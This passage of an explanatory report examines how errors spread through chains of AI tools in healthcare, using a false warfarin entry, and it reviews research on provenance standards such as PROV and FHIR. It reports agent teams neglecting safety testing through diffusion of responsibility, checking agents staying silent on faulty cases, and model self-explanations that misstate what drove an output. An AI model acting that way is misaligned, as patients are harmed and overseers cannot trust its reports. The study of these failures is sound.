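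The chance that correct work stays correct may also fall over time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. One possible cause is self-conditioning, in which a model makes new errors because its earlier ones are in its input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that 20 to 48 per cent of failures on three sets of agent tasks resemble self-conditioning, though it notes that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. Most of this evidence concerns one agent reading its own history. A tool from another company might receive only the latest output, without the history of errors that could prompt new ones but also without the context needed for repair.

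### Shared errors

Hospitals that use tools from different companies may still see the same mistakes, because two companies can build on the same model and even separate models often err alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

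Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also traces some of the apparent structure in models' errors to shared prompts, shared random seeds and a preference for certain answer letters. Forecasting avoids the answer-letter problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Confident errors may also overlap, but the evidence in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) comes from only 46 questions and is not statistically significant.

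When two tools fail on the same cases, the chain is more likely to be entirely correct, but the second tool cannot correct the errors it shares with the first. Suppose that each tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both are right in 90 per cent and both wrong in 10 per cent. This is part of the reason the product rule can underestimate how often a chain is entirely correct. The shared errors are also harder to notice. If company E's agent uses the same model as company A's scribe and rereads an ambiguous sentence such as "on warfarin until March, then review", it may well misread the sentence in the same way, and its agreement would look like confirmation.

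### How the tools are connected

The arrangement of the tools matters as well as their number. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same budget. The study's best-known results, its error amplification factors, are easy to misread.

| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Amplification factor |
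|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart and software joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | One agent directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | One agent directs, and the others also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

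The factor of 17.2 estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The study also defines a simpler ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.18 for independent teams and about 1.0 for the other three. Once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor had no significant relationship with success.

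The independent teams weren't chains either, since their agents worked side by side. The study's results on different kinds of task are more relevant to the warfarin case. Teams did 57 to 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate enquiries, but 39 to 70 per cent worse on a planning game in which each move depends on the last. Companies A to E divide their work along commercial lines, whether or not that suits the task.

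More recently, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where an error enters. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, they gave factual errors to teams of agents answering questions from several documents, using three Qwen models and six team structures, including a simple sequence. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

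Company B's record system, which both C's tool and D's agent read, is a shared input of this kind. An error that reaches only one tool looks much less dangerous in the experiment, but this is partly because the other agents still had the correct information. Company E's agent, however, receives only what D's agent sends, so for E an error by D alone could be as damaging as an error in the shared record.

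Studies that count errors inside a team of agents, rather than wrong final answers, can exaggerate how far errors spread. As its title suggests, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a test in which an automated judge counted one agent's report of another's mistake as a new mistake.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, unlike the chains described so far, a later tool's output returns to an earlier one, so the same error can pass through the chain again. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates this for five kinds of office tool in primary care: scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referral management. It used 1,000 artificial patients from Synthea, a program that generates realistic medical records, and ran each arrangement of the tools 100 times.

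Its main measure, the cascade amplification factor, compares the error that builds up across the chained tools with the sum of their individual errors. A factor of 1.0 means that the errors add up, a lower factor means that some cancel out, and a higher factor means that the total exceeds the sum. The study's preset threshold for clinical importance was 1.2.

| Arrangement | Amplification factor | Interval |
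|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| Five tools, no feedback | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| Five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

With all five tools in use, about 61 per cent of the simulated harm concerned care, mainly patients not getting treatment they needed. The paper concludes that regulators should "govern the loop, not the tool".

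These results are only partly evidence about real clinics. Several inputs came from published research, including a 2 per cent rise in the recorded amount of doctors' work, an 8-percentage-point shift towards higher billing codes and a 28 per cent error rate in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. But the way the errors combine is a design choice in the simulation. One would expect a factor near 1.0 if each tool contributes its own error and none interact. The higher total in a loop follows almost directly from sending errors round again, and the size of the rise, 2.245, depends on how strongly referrals affect scheduling in the model. The intervals reflect chance differences between the 100 runs, so they are little guide to whether the inputs are right for a real clinic.

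The total error depends heavily on how much of it the loop returns. If a fraction g returns on each round, the total is 1 + g + g² + … times the original error, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below one. Returning 10 per cent on each round therefore increases the total by about 11 per cent, while returning 55 per cent more than doubles it, roughly as in the simulation. If g reaches one, the total grows without limit.

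*From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives a related threshold for networks of agents. Errors grow at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which one agent misleads another and δ is the rate of correction. The term ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A, the table of which agents read which others, and it measures how strongly the connections reinforce one another. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no output returns to its source. An error can still spread once to every agent downstream, as the warfarin entry did, but it can't return to earlier agents and be reinforced.

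The simulation paper links its result to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another before anyone can step in. A feedback loop makes the interactions in an otherwise simple chain harder to foresee, and agents that file and answer requests within seconds make the chain tightly coupled. The theory explains why such systems are worrying but does not estimate how often accidents will happen in them.

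A real loop may already be forming between hospitals and insurers. Shryock (2026), in *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse*, describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report on prior authorisation. The report warns that if both sides use AI, the result can be "bot wars", with more messages, denials and appeals but no answer to the clinical question. In the warfarin case, D's agent could respond to each refusal by filing the same note again. Small errors also deserve attention, because in a follow-up simulation, *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), tiny disturbances repeated through a loop did far more damage than a single larger one without feedback.

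The record can form another loop. If company A's scribe uses old notes to draft a new one, it may copy "takes warfarin" into the next visit's note, and the record will then contain two entries that seem to support each other. But a loop can also return an error to someone who can correct it. If E's refusal reaches the doctor, the doctor may ask the patient about warfarin and learn that the patient stopped taking it in March. The doctor may never have that conversation if D's agent simply resubmits the request.

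## Checks between one tool and the next

A check at any of the four handoffs could in principle have stopped the false warfarin entry. Its chance of success would have depended mainly on what it compared the entry with.

Format validation checks whether a message follows the rules of its format, so it would have accepted "takes warfarin", a valid entry. It would have helped only if the scribe had recorded everything correctly and B's system had then dropped the status and dates. In that case, company C's tool could have rejected the list because they were missing.

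Comparison with the source means checking the note against a recording or transcript of the consultation. This check had the best chance of catching the error because the patient's sentence directly contradicts the note, but only company A had the audio needed to run it. Further along the chain, the only source available is usually the previous tool's output. Company D's request matched B's record, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) similarly reports that AI summaries of patients' records included tentative diagnoses that AI-written notes had suggested without support, and that standard quality measures did not detect them.

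Even a recording can contain the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations with 20 planted interpreting mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its note, and another repeated 12. The first repeated 8 of the 10 mistakes in translating the patient's words, and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2, respectively, of the 10 mistakes in translating the clinician's words, presumably because they also had the clinician's original words in the language of the note.

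A critic agent is an AI model that checks another model's work for mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave eight critic designs a transcript and pairs of notes that differed by a single error. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the critics scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. "Takes warfarin" is an altered fact, so a critic with the transcript would probably have noticed it. If the scribe had left warfarin out, the critic would have done little better than chance. Critics found more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods found only 36.9 per cent of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the sound ones.

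The last kind of check is a human signature. The doctor had heard the sentence about March and could have checked the note against memory. A staff member who approved D's request without having met the patient could have checked it only against the record, which was wrong.

### Later agents as checkers

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents correct earlier ones. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and solved the task, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering programming, logic and school or university entrance exams. Each arrangement ran once with a plain handoff and once with a structured one, which validated every agent's output and passed it on in a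 consistent format.

With the structured handoff, accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. The changes ranged from −2.3 to +36.2 percentage points, with a median gain of only 1.6 points. The largest gain was on the programming problems, where the accuracy of three copies of Claude rose from 61.4 to 97.6 per cent.

The handoffs can explain little of that gain. In the structured version, Claude's first answers as planner were right 96 per cent of the time before any other agent had seen them, while the same model working alone scored 53.5 per cent. Most of the difference probably came from how the structured version posed the question or read the answer.

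Later agents repaired a wrong answer in 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of cases, depending on the model and role, and spoiled a correct one in 0.3 to 1.9 per cent. Every model repaired more answers than it spoiled in both roles. The percentages appear to be shares of all the exam questions, including those with nothing to repair, so they would understate the chance of repairing a wrong answer. If so, Claude as executor corrected roughly half of the wrong answers it received. Most of those wrong answers probably came from GPT-4o, which got 40 per cent of the exam questions wrong as planner.

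A repair rate of one half is far higher than the rates of under 8 per cent for agents that resumed their own failed runs. But Barrak's later agents had the original question and could solve it afresh, whereas company C's tool has no access to the consultation. The structured version also cost two to three times as much as a single model, and took 20 to 25 seconds in the heavier arrangements and about two in light ones. All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

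### Diffusion of responsibility

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present. This is called diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes somebody else will act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens among AI agents.

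In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In another, they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract many views, and again no program could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders that all used the same Claude model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's.

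| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a buyer could not have predicted how a team would behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing the same team on different work.

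On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed cases and to fix them. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better than the recommender result.

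Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped two of the models on the sepsis task.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This raised the sepsis score 32 points above the ordinary team's, while using a single agent raised it by 24. On the recommender task, the remedy brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. It was also the most effective remedy when teams using Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

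Part of the improvement comes from greater caution. Software that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score, but at great expense. The specification on its own raised the sepsis score without making agents test more or find more problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it led the agents to choose more conservatively. The safety lead, by contrast, changed what the teams tested and fixed. The role resembles Thompson's design responsibility, except that the lead could change other agents' work directly, while Thompson's designers might only recommend changes.

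In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents each completed one step of a simulated supply chain and reported any irregularity. Some instructions made each agent individually responsible for raising the alarm, and others made the responsibility collective. Arslan predicted that collective wording would do more damage as more companies shared the six steps, but the estimated change was about one percentage point for each of the two models, in opposite directions, and neither estimate differed reliably from zero.

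The wording may still have had an effect of its own. In an exploratory analysis, wording about individual responsibility improved the agents' ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones by 3.8 points for one model and 5.9 for the other, regardless of the number of companies. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a clear gain appeared only with the most emphatic of three wordings.

Arslan changed a paragraph of instructions, kept the same six steps and the same duty to report, and counted alarms from agents that could not repair anything. Srinivasan and colleagues changed how many agents did the work and what each could alter, and measured the finished product. Their attempt to solve the problem through wording, which made every coder personally responsible, also failed. Both experiments suggest that a hospital would gain more from giving one agent or person the means to stop an error than from adding a sentence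 about responsibility to every tool's instructions.

The lack of an alarm from a checking agent may also be weak evidence that the output is correct. When Arslan screened seven cheaper models on faulty cases, three of them raised no alarm in 300 attempts each.

### What scribes get wrong and what clinicians catch

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors and rated which were important enough to review. That model and another from a different company then tried to refute those findings. Of the 565 notes, 31.3 per cent contained at least one error that survived this check. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. For example, one scribe recorded that a patient took nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody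 had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen. Two of the scribes missed a change of mind, much as company A's did. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but the notes recorded the splint as fitted.

The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is, ranging from 28 to 97 per cent in a sample of the notes. The scribes also had no patient records to draw on. Records might have prevented the invented identities and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the overall figure to 24.8 per cent.

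Error rates look much lower when measured per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47 per cent. They judged that 44 per cent of those inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment. If such errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would still have a 31 per cent chance of containing at least one.

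These figures describe drafts that clinicians have not yet corrected. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 52 scribe studies in which formal accuracy checks were rare, so most evidence on how many errors clinicians catch comes from related tasks. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where clinicians reviewed 58 AI-drafted documents. They edited 48 of them and removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final medical records. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages.

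Errors that look plausible seem much harder to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic that found its AI scribe had turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care". A doctor would almost certainly notice that, but could easily miss "takes warfarin" in the notes of a patient who stopped taking it in March.

Thorough review can work well. According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But older speech recognition mostly produces misheard words, which look odd and are easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

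Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes review harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Real systems may err less often than this simulated one did. But many of the radiologists followed false suggestions even though they could see the mammograms themselves, so access to the source does not guarantee an independent check.

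### The moral crumple zone

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in a 2019 article, naming it after the part of a car that protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation rather than the person.

One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had to work out quickly what had happened. They made serious mistakes, and much of the later discussion focused on them. Elish argues that the division of work between crew and automation helped make such mistakes likely, and that the focus on the pilots drew attention away from that division.

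A doctor who signs an AI scribe's notes is in a similar position. The doctor did not choose the model, usually cannot tell which sentences are least reliable, and must keep to the clinic's schedule. Yet Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not AI wrote them.

The argument for requiring a signature is that somebody has to check, and a person whose reputation and licence are at risk has a reason to do it. If nobody signs, company B can assume that A checked the note, and the hospital can assume that B did. The team experiments give this argument some support, because a single safety lead succeeded in them. But the agents had no careers to lose, so the result supports clear authority rather than fear of blame. The lead also had far more power than most signers, since it could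 run the whole system and change any part of it.

An incentive to check is useful only to someone who can act on it, and the most obvious requirement is time. *For the record* reports a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft, or 90 minutes for a clinic of 20 patients. A hospital that fills the time saved by the scribe with extra appointments is in effect deciding that doctors will skim the drafts.

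The doctor signing the note also needs a source to check it against. Memory may be enough straight after a consultation, but by the evening the doctor may not remember which of 20 patients had stopped warfarin. A link from each medication entry to the relevant seconds of the recording would make the check quick. Because of automation bias, it might be even better to ask the doctor for the current medication before showing the scribe's version.

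The third condition is the power to stop a note from spreading. An unsigned note should stay out of company B's system, and a doctor who finds a mistake later should be able to recall the copies that C's and D's tools have already used. Without that power, the signature does little except identify someone to blame. A hospital can check whether its signers catch errors by comparing the original drafts with the signed notes and counting the mistakes that remain. Counting edits is a poor substitute, as Yesil points out, because it leaves out the errors the clinician missed.

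### Blocking or proceeding by default

A hospital also has to decide what the next tool should do when evidence is missing or a check raises a doubt. The tool can wait until someone supplies the evidence, or it can proceed, perhaps with a warning attached.

A check that catches more omissions may also block more sound notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the method that finds 36.9 per cent of faulty notes would block about 37 of them, along with about 56 of the 900 sound notes. Staff would have to review all 93 blocked notes, and 63 faulty notes would still go through. Another method that Fox and colleagues tested would block fewer notes, about 25 faulty and 24 sound. The alarm thresholds from their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would need to measure its own rates.

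Let q be the share of blocked notes that are really faulty, H the average harm from acting on a faulty note, and D the cost of delaying a note for review. If the reviewers always reach the right answer, blocking costs D for each note and proceeding costs qH. Blocking is therefore better when:

qH > D

With 37 faulty notes among 93, q is about 0.40, so blocking is worthwhile if the error would do more than 2.5 times as much harm as the delay. An error in a list of current drugs could easily exceed that threshold, but a missing detail about a patient's job usually would not. The calculation leaves out one drawback of blocking, that frequent false alarms lead people to dismiss real ones, as the Therac-25 operator did.

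The right default also differs between the tools in the warfarin case. Company D's agent could reasonably wait for the doctor to confirm the medication list before filing, since a short delay usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal and an appeal. Agents seem able to follow such a rule, since a plain label that work must stop eliminated forbidden requests in the office-task experiment.

Company C's tool is harder to judge. If it blocked every prescription for a patient with no recorded allergy status, it would delay much ordinary care, but if it showed no warning, the doctor might take that as reassurance. It could instead let the prescription proceed and display "allergy status unknown". It could also show the warfarin warning with the date somebody last confirmed the entry.

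If company E's agent refuses a request because the evidence is doubtful, the patient loses the treatment, even if refusing seems cautious. Asking the hospital would keep the request open while someone checked. The insurer has less reason to prefer this, because it may save money while the patient waits, and the delay mostly harms the patient. In an emergency, even a short wait could be too long, and a doctor treating a bleeding patient would want to see an unconfirmed warfarin entry immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

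## Records of where an output came from

A hospital can mark the warfarin entry as unconfirmed only if it knows how the entry arose, and it can recall the entry only if it knows which tools have used it. Both tasks require provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, what happened to it and who or what was involved. The most widely used vocabulary for such records is PROV. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted it in 2013.

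### The warfarin case as a graph

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. In PROV, people, organisations and running software can all be agents, so the term covers even company A's scribe, which only writes text.

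Named relations connect the nodes. An activity "used" an entity, and an entity "was generated by" an activity. One entity "was derived from" another if it transforms, updates or builds on it. An entity "was attributed to" an agent, an activity "was associated with" an agent, and one agent "acted on behalf of" another. In the warfarin case, each row below is one activity:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Agent | Acted on behalf of |
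|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Recording of the consultation | Draft note | A's scribe | Hospital |
| Signing | Draft note | Signed note | Doctor | Hospital |
| Filing | Signed note | Record entry | B's record system | Hospital |
| Drug check | Record entry | Warning | C's tool | Hospital |
| Asking for approval | Record entry | Request | D's agent | Hospital |
| Review | Request | Refusal | E's agent | Insurer |

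To find the error, an investigator starts at the refusal and follows the "was derived from" links back through the request, the record entry, the signed note and the draft note to the recording. The query returns each of these and the agent responsible for it. The error began in the draft note, the only entity that is wrong about warfarin while everything it was derived from is right. The scribe generated it from a recording in which the patient says the opposite. A second query, run forwards from the draft note, lists everything that needs correcting, including C's warning, which the first query does not return.

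The graph narrows the search to five comparisons, but a person or another model still has to make them. An output also doesn't necessarily derive from everything used to produce it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it. The painting activity used the colour, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Likewise, D's agent may read the patient's whole record and base its request on two lines. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that one thing derives from another, so software that logs only what each tool read and wrote will return too many possible sources of the error.

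PROV also has no way to state how much responsibility each agent bears. When one agent acts on behalf of another, the second keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The graph can show that the scribe worked for the hospital, but not how the two should share the blame.

### Provenance and AuditEvent in FHIR

FHIR adapts PROV in its Provenance resource. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, from the ballot version of FHIR's sixth release (the fifth is current), assigns one Provenance resource to each activity. The "target" field lists what the activity produced, "entity" lists what it used, and "agent" lists who took part and for whom. Only a target and one agent are mandatory, so a valid resource could name the scribe and omit the recording. The backward query would then end at the draft note, with no recording to compare it with.

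A related resource, AuditEvent, records the use of data. The application that creates or changes an entry prepares its Provenance, while the system that answers a request often writes the AuditEvent at the time of the request. A Provenance resource would show that the scribe drafted the warfarin entry, and AuditEvents in B's system would show that C's tool and D's agent later read it. A hospital needs both for a recall. Even with both, B's records would end with D's agent reading the entry, because D's own software sent the request to the insurer.

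The record also needs to show which version of a source was used. Suppose B's staff correct the entry after the patient complains, and D's Provenance points only to "the medication entry". Anyone who follows the pointer will find a correct entry and conclude that D or E made the mistake. PROV avoids this by treating the entry before and after correction as two entities. FHIR references can point to a particular version, and HL7 says they usually do in Provenance, but FHIR does not require every system to keep versions.

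### Labels for AI involvement

Neither resource was designed with AI in mind. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide explains how to use them, along with a simple label, to show when AI has produced or changed health data. The guide has two levels, and only the first is compulsory.

| What a reader can learn | Where it is recorded | Required |
|---|---|---|
| AI influenced some part of this resource | The code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") in `meta.security` | Yes |
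| Which elements it influenced | The same code on each element | No |
| Which AI system, and which version | A Device resource, linked from Provenance | No |
| Who reviewed the output | A further agent in Provenance | No |
| The prompt and the patient data supplied | Entities in Provenance | No |
| How the model was built and tested | A model card, linked from Device or Provenance | No |

The label is in the same place in every type of resource, so software can check for it without a second query. To learn more, the software searches for Provenance resources that have the entry as their target and AIAST as their reason. An empty result means only that nobody recorded the details, and HL7 forbids receiving systems from treating it as a sign that no AI was involved.

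The code would give the scribe's unread draft the same label as the same note after the doctor had carefully reviewed it. HL7 also defines AI broadly enough to include any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. If hospitals follow that definition, much of a typical record could be labeled, and doctors would probably stop noticing the label. The label also relies on the system that produced the data to declare its use of AI, and the guide offers no method for detecting AI that a system fails to declare.

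The optional level is more useful after an accident. In an earlier version, HL7 describes a hospital that learns that one of its models has been producing dangerous output. Everything the model wrote should trace back to a single Device resource, so one search would find the affected patients. A hospital that had recorded only labels could find all its AI-written entries but couldn't tell which came from the faulty model.

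In November 2026, HL7's guide was still a trial-use document. Its working text was numbered version 1.0.0 and carried a notice that it was not an authorised publication. The ballot had closed in January, according to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026), whose model card is one of two formats the guide supports. HL7 has since made the label compulsory and added a way to state how certain an AI inference is. ASTP/ONC mentions the guide as emerging work and leaves implementers to decide how to manage provenance and audit.

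There is little evidence that the guide is in use. At an HL7 testing event in September 2025, one system labelled AI-altered data and another recognised the labels, according to the *Connectathon 40 Track Report* (2025), which counts at least nine attendees. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the minutes of an online meeting, describes live use in two German practices with about ten doctors. The engineer responsible, Malte Sussdorff, said that adding the guide to the product took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. At the time, the product recorded Provenance but not the label, and Sussdorff opened a ticket during the meeting to add the label. There may be other users. The short implementation time suggests that technical difficulty isn't the main barrier to adoption.

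The guide does not address how to record several AI models in sequence, which is a more serious gap for the warfarin case. An earlier draft listed exchanges between agents and calls to outside tools among the things worth recording, but the current list omits them. The German product is a short chain in which one model turns speech into text, another step removes identifying details, a language model suggests FHIR entries and the doctor approves them. Sussdorff's team saves the transcribed text as a separate resource with its own Provenance before passing it on, so each AI step has its own record. This works because one team controls the whole pipeline. Companies A to E would each have to keep such records and refer to the others' records by identifiers they all recognised. Whether they could do so depends partly on what information agent protocols carry.

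### What a copied sentence loses

Suppose the warfarin entry has a label and complete Provenance, and a doctor copies "takes warfarin" from the screen into a referral letter. The letter is a new document, with the doctor as its author. It has no link to the scribe or the recording, and no AIAST code, because the code belonged to the resource the words came from. In FHIR, a Provenance resource points to its target, but the target need not point back, so even software that copies a whole entry can leave its Provenance behind unless it retrieves both.

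Company C's tool might later read the letter, which would look like a second, human source for the claim that the patient takes warfarin. A backward query from the tool's warning would stop at the doctor.

Converting an entry between formats can also lose its label. The guide covers only data in FHIR and does not yet support HL7 version 2 messages or clinical documents such as C-CDA. It therefore gives no method for carrying the label into a version 2 message, and if the label is lost there, a system that converts the message back into FHIR would have no information from which to restore it. An AI tool that rewrites the entry should at least add its own label, but that label would show only that AI was involved in the rewriting.

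Before the copying starts, it would help to link each extracted entry to the exact span of source text it came from. Health Samurai's minutes mention a team that stores such references. Sam Schifman of Red Hat argued that they belong in Provenance, since they would otherwise bloat every entry. That is tidier for most readers, but Provenance is also the part most easily lost, and these references are the most useful evidence.

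### Prompts, model calls and tool calls

An investigator trying to explain why D's agent filed its request would want the prompt it received, the model's response and the tools it called. PROV has no specific terms for these, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response attributed to the agent. The tool execution "was informed by" the model call. Ordinary data and software steps belong to the same graph, so a query can trace a sensor reading through a prompt to a decision and its consequences.

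The team at Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories in the United States built this into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording workflows. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code to capture its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the language model captures prompts and responses.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a workflow that imitated one under development for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among those settings. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the object. They describe five queries, including one that traces a bad decision back to its source and forward to every result it affected.

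The demonstration shows that the graph can represent such a workflow and answer those questions. It includes no measurements of storage or delay, and nobody tested whether the graph helped investigators find inserted faults or work faster. The query about a bad decision also begins only after somebody has noticed that the decision was bad. All the records go into one database, so five competing companies would have to agree on who ran it.

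### What influenced an output and what supports it

One of the five queries retrieves "the reasoning behind the decision", which in practice means the text of the model's response. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates what influenced an output from what supports it. This distinction is a reason to be careful with the response text, because a model's explanation of its own output may cite a passage that had no effect or omit one that did.

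An input influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. To test whether the warfarin entry influenced the refusal, an investigator could rerun E's agent without the entry and see whether it approves the request. Because the agent might answer differently on two identical runs, a fair test would need several runs with the entry and several without. A source supports a claim if its content gives good reason to believe the claim, which the investigator can judge by reading it. The recording plainly contradicts the claim that the patient takes warfarin.

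The information that influenced a decision can differ from the evidence that supports it. The false entry changed the refusal without giving a sound reason for it. E's agent might also attach a genuine clinical guideline to a refusal it would have issued anyway, so that the guideline supports the decision but did not influence it. A hospital that asks only for supporting evidence could receive a well-referenced refusal and never learn what triggered it.

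In this scheme, the scribe's faulty draft note derives from the recording, because the scribe made the note by processing the recording, but the recording does not support it. Wang and colleagues call derivation without support an "attributable hallucination". The backward query therefore needs a second step, in which somebody checks each derivation for support and stops at the first that fails.

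Software can record that a tool read an entry and wrote a request, but it usually can't record whether the entry changed the request or justified it. Someone has to infer whether it changed the request by experiment, and whether it justified the request by reading. The survey applies the same point to responsibility. A log can show that an agent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it, and finding the responsible step takes further work. Whether the outcome would have been different is the causal test that Thompson started from, and even a complete log doesn't make that test easier to apply.

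None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets the survey catalogues evaluates the complete provenance chain. Some test whether sources support claims, and others test whether tools are safe or whether a method can locate a failure, so a company that advertises full traceability has no common test to pass. The survey may have missed a suitable benchmark, because it collected works by following citations from 15 starting points. Its authors also judged the coverage without an independent second coder.

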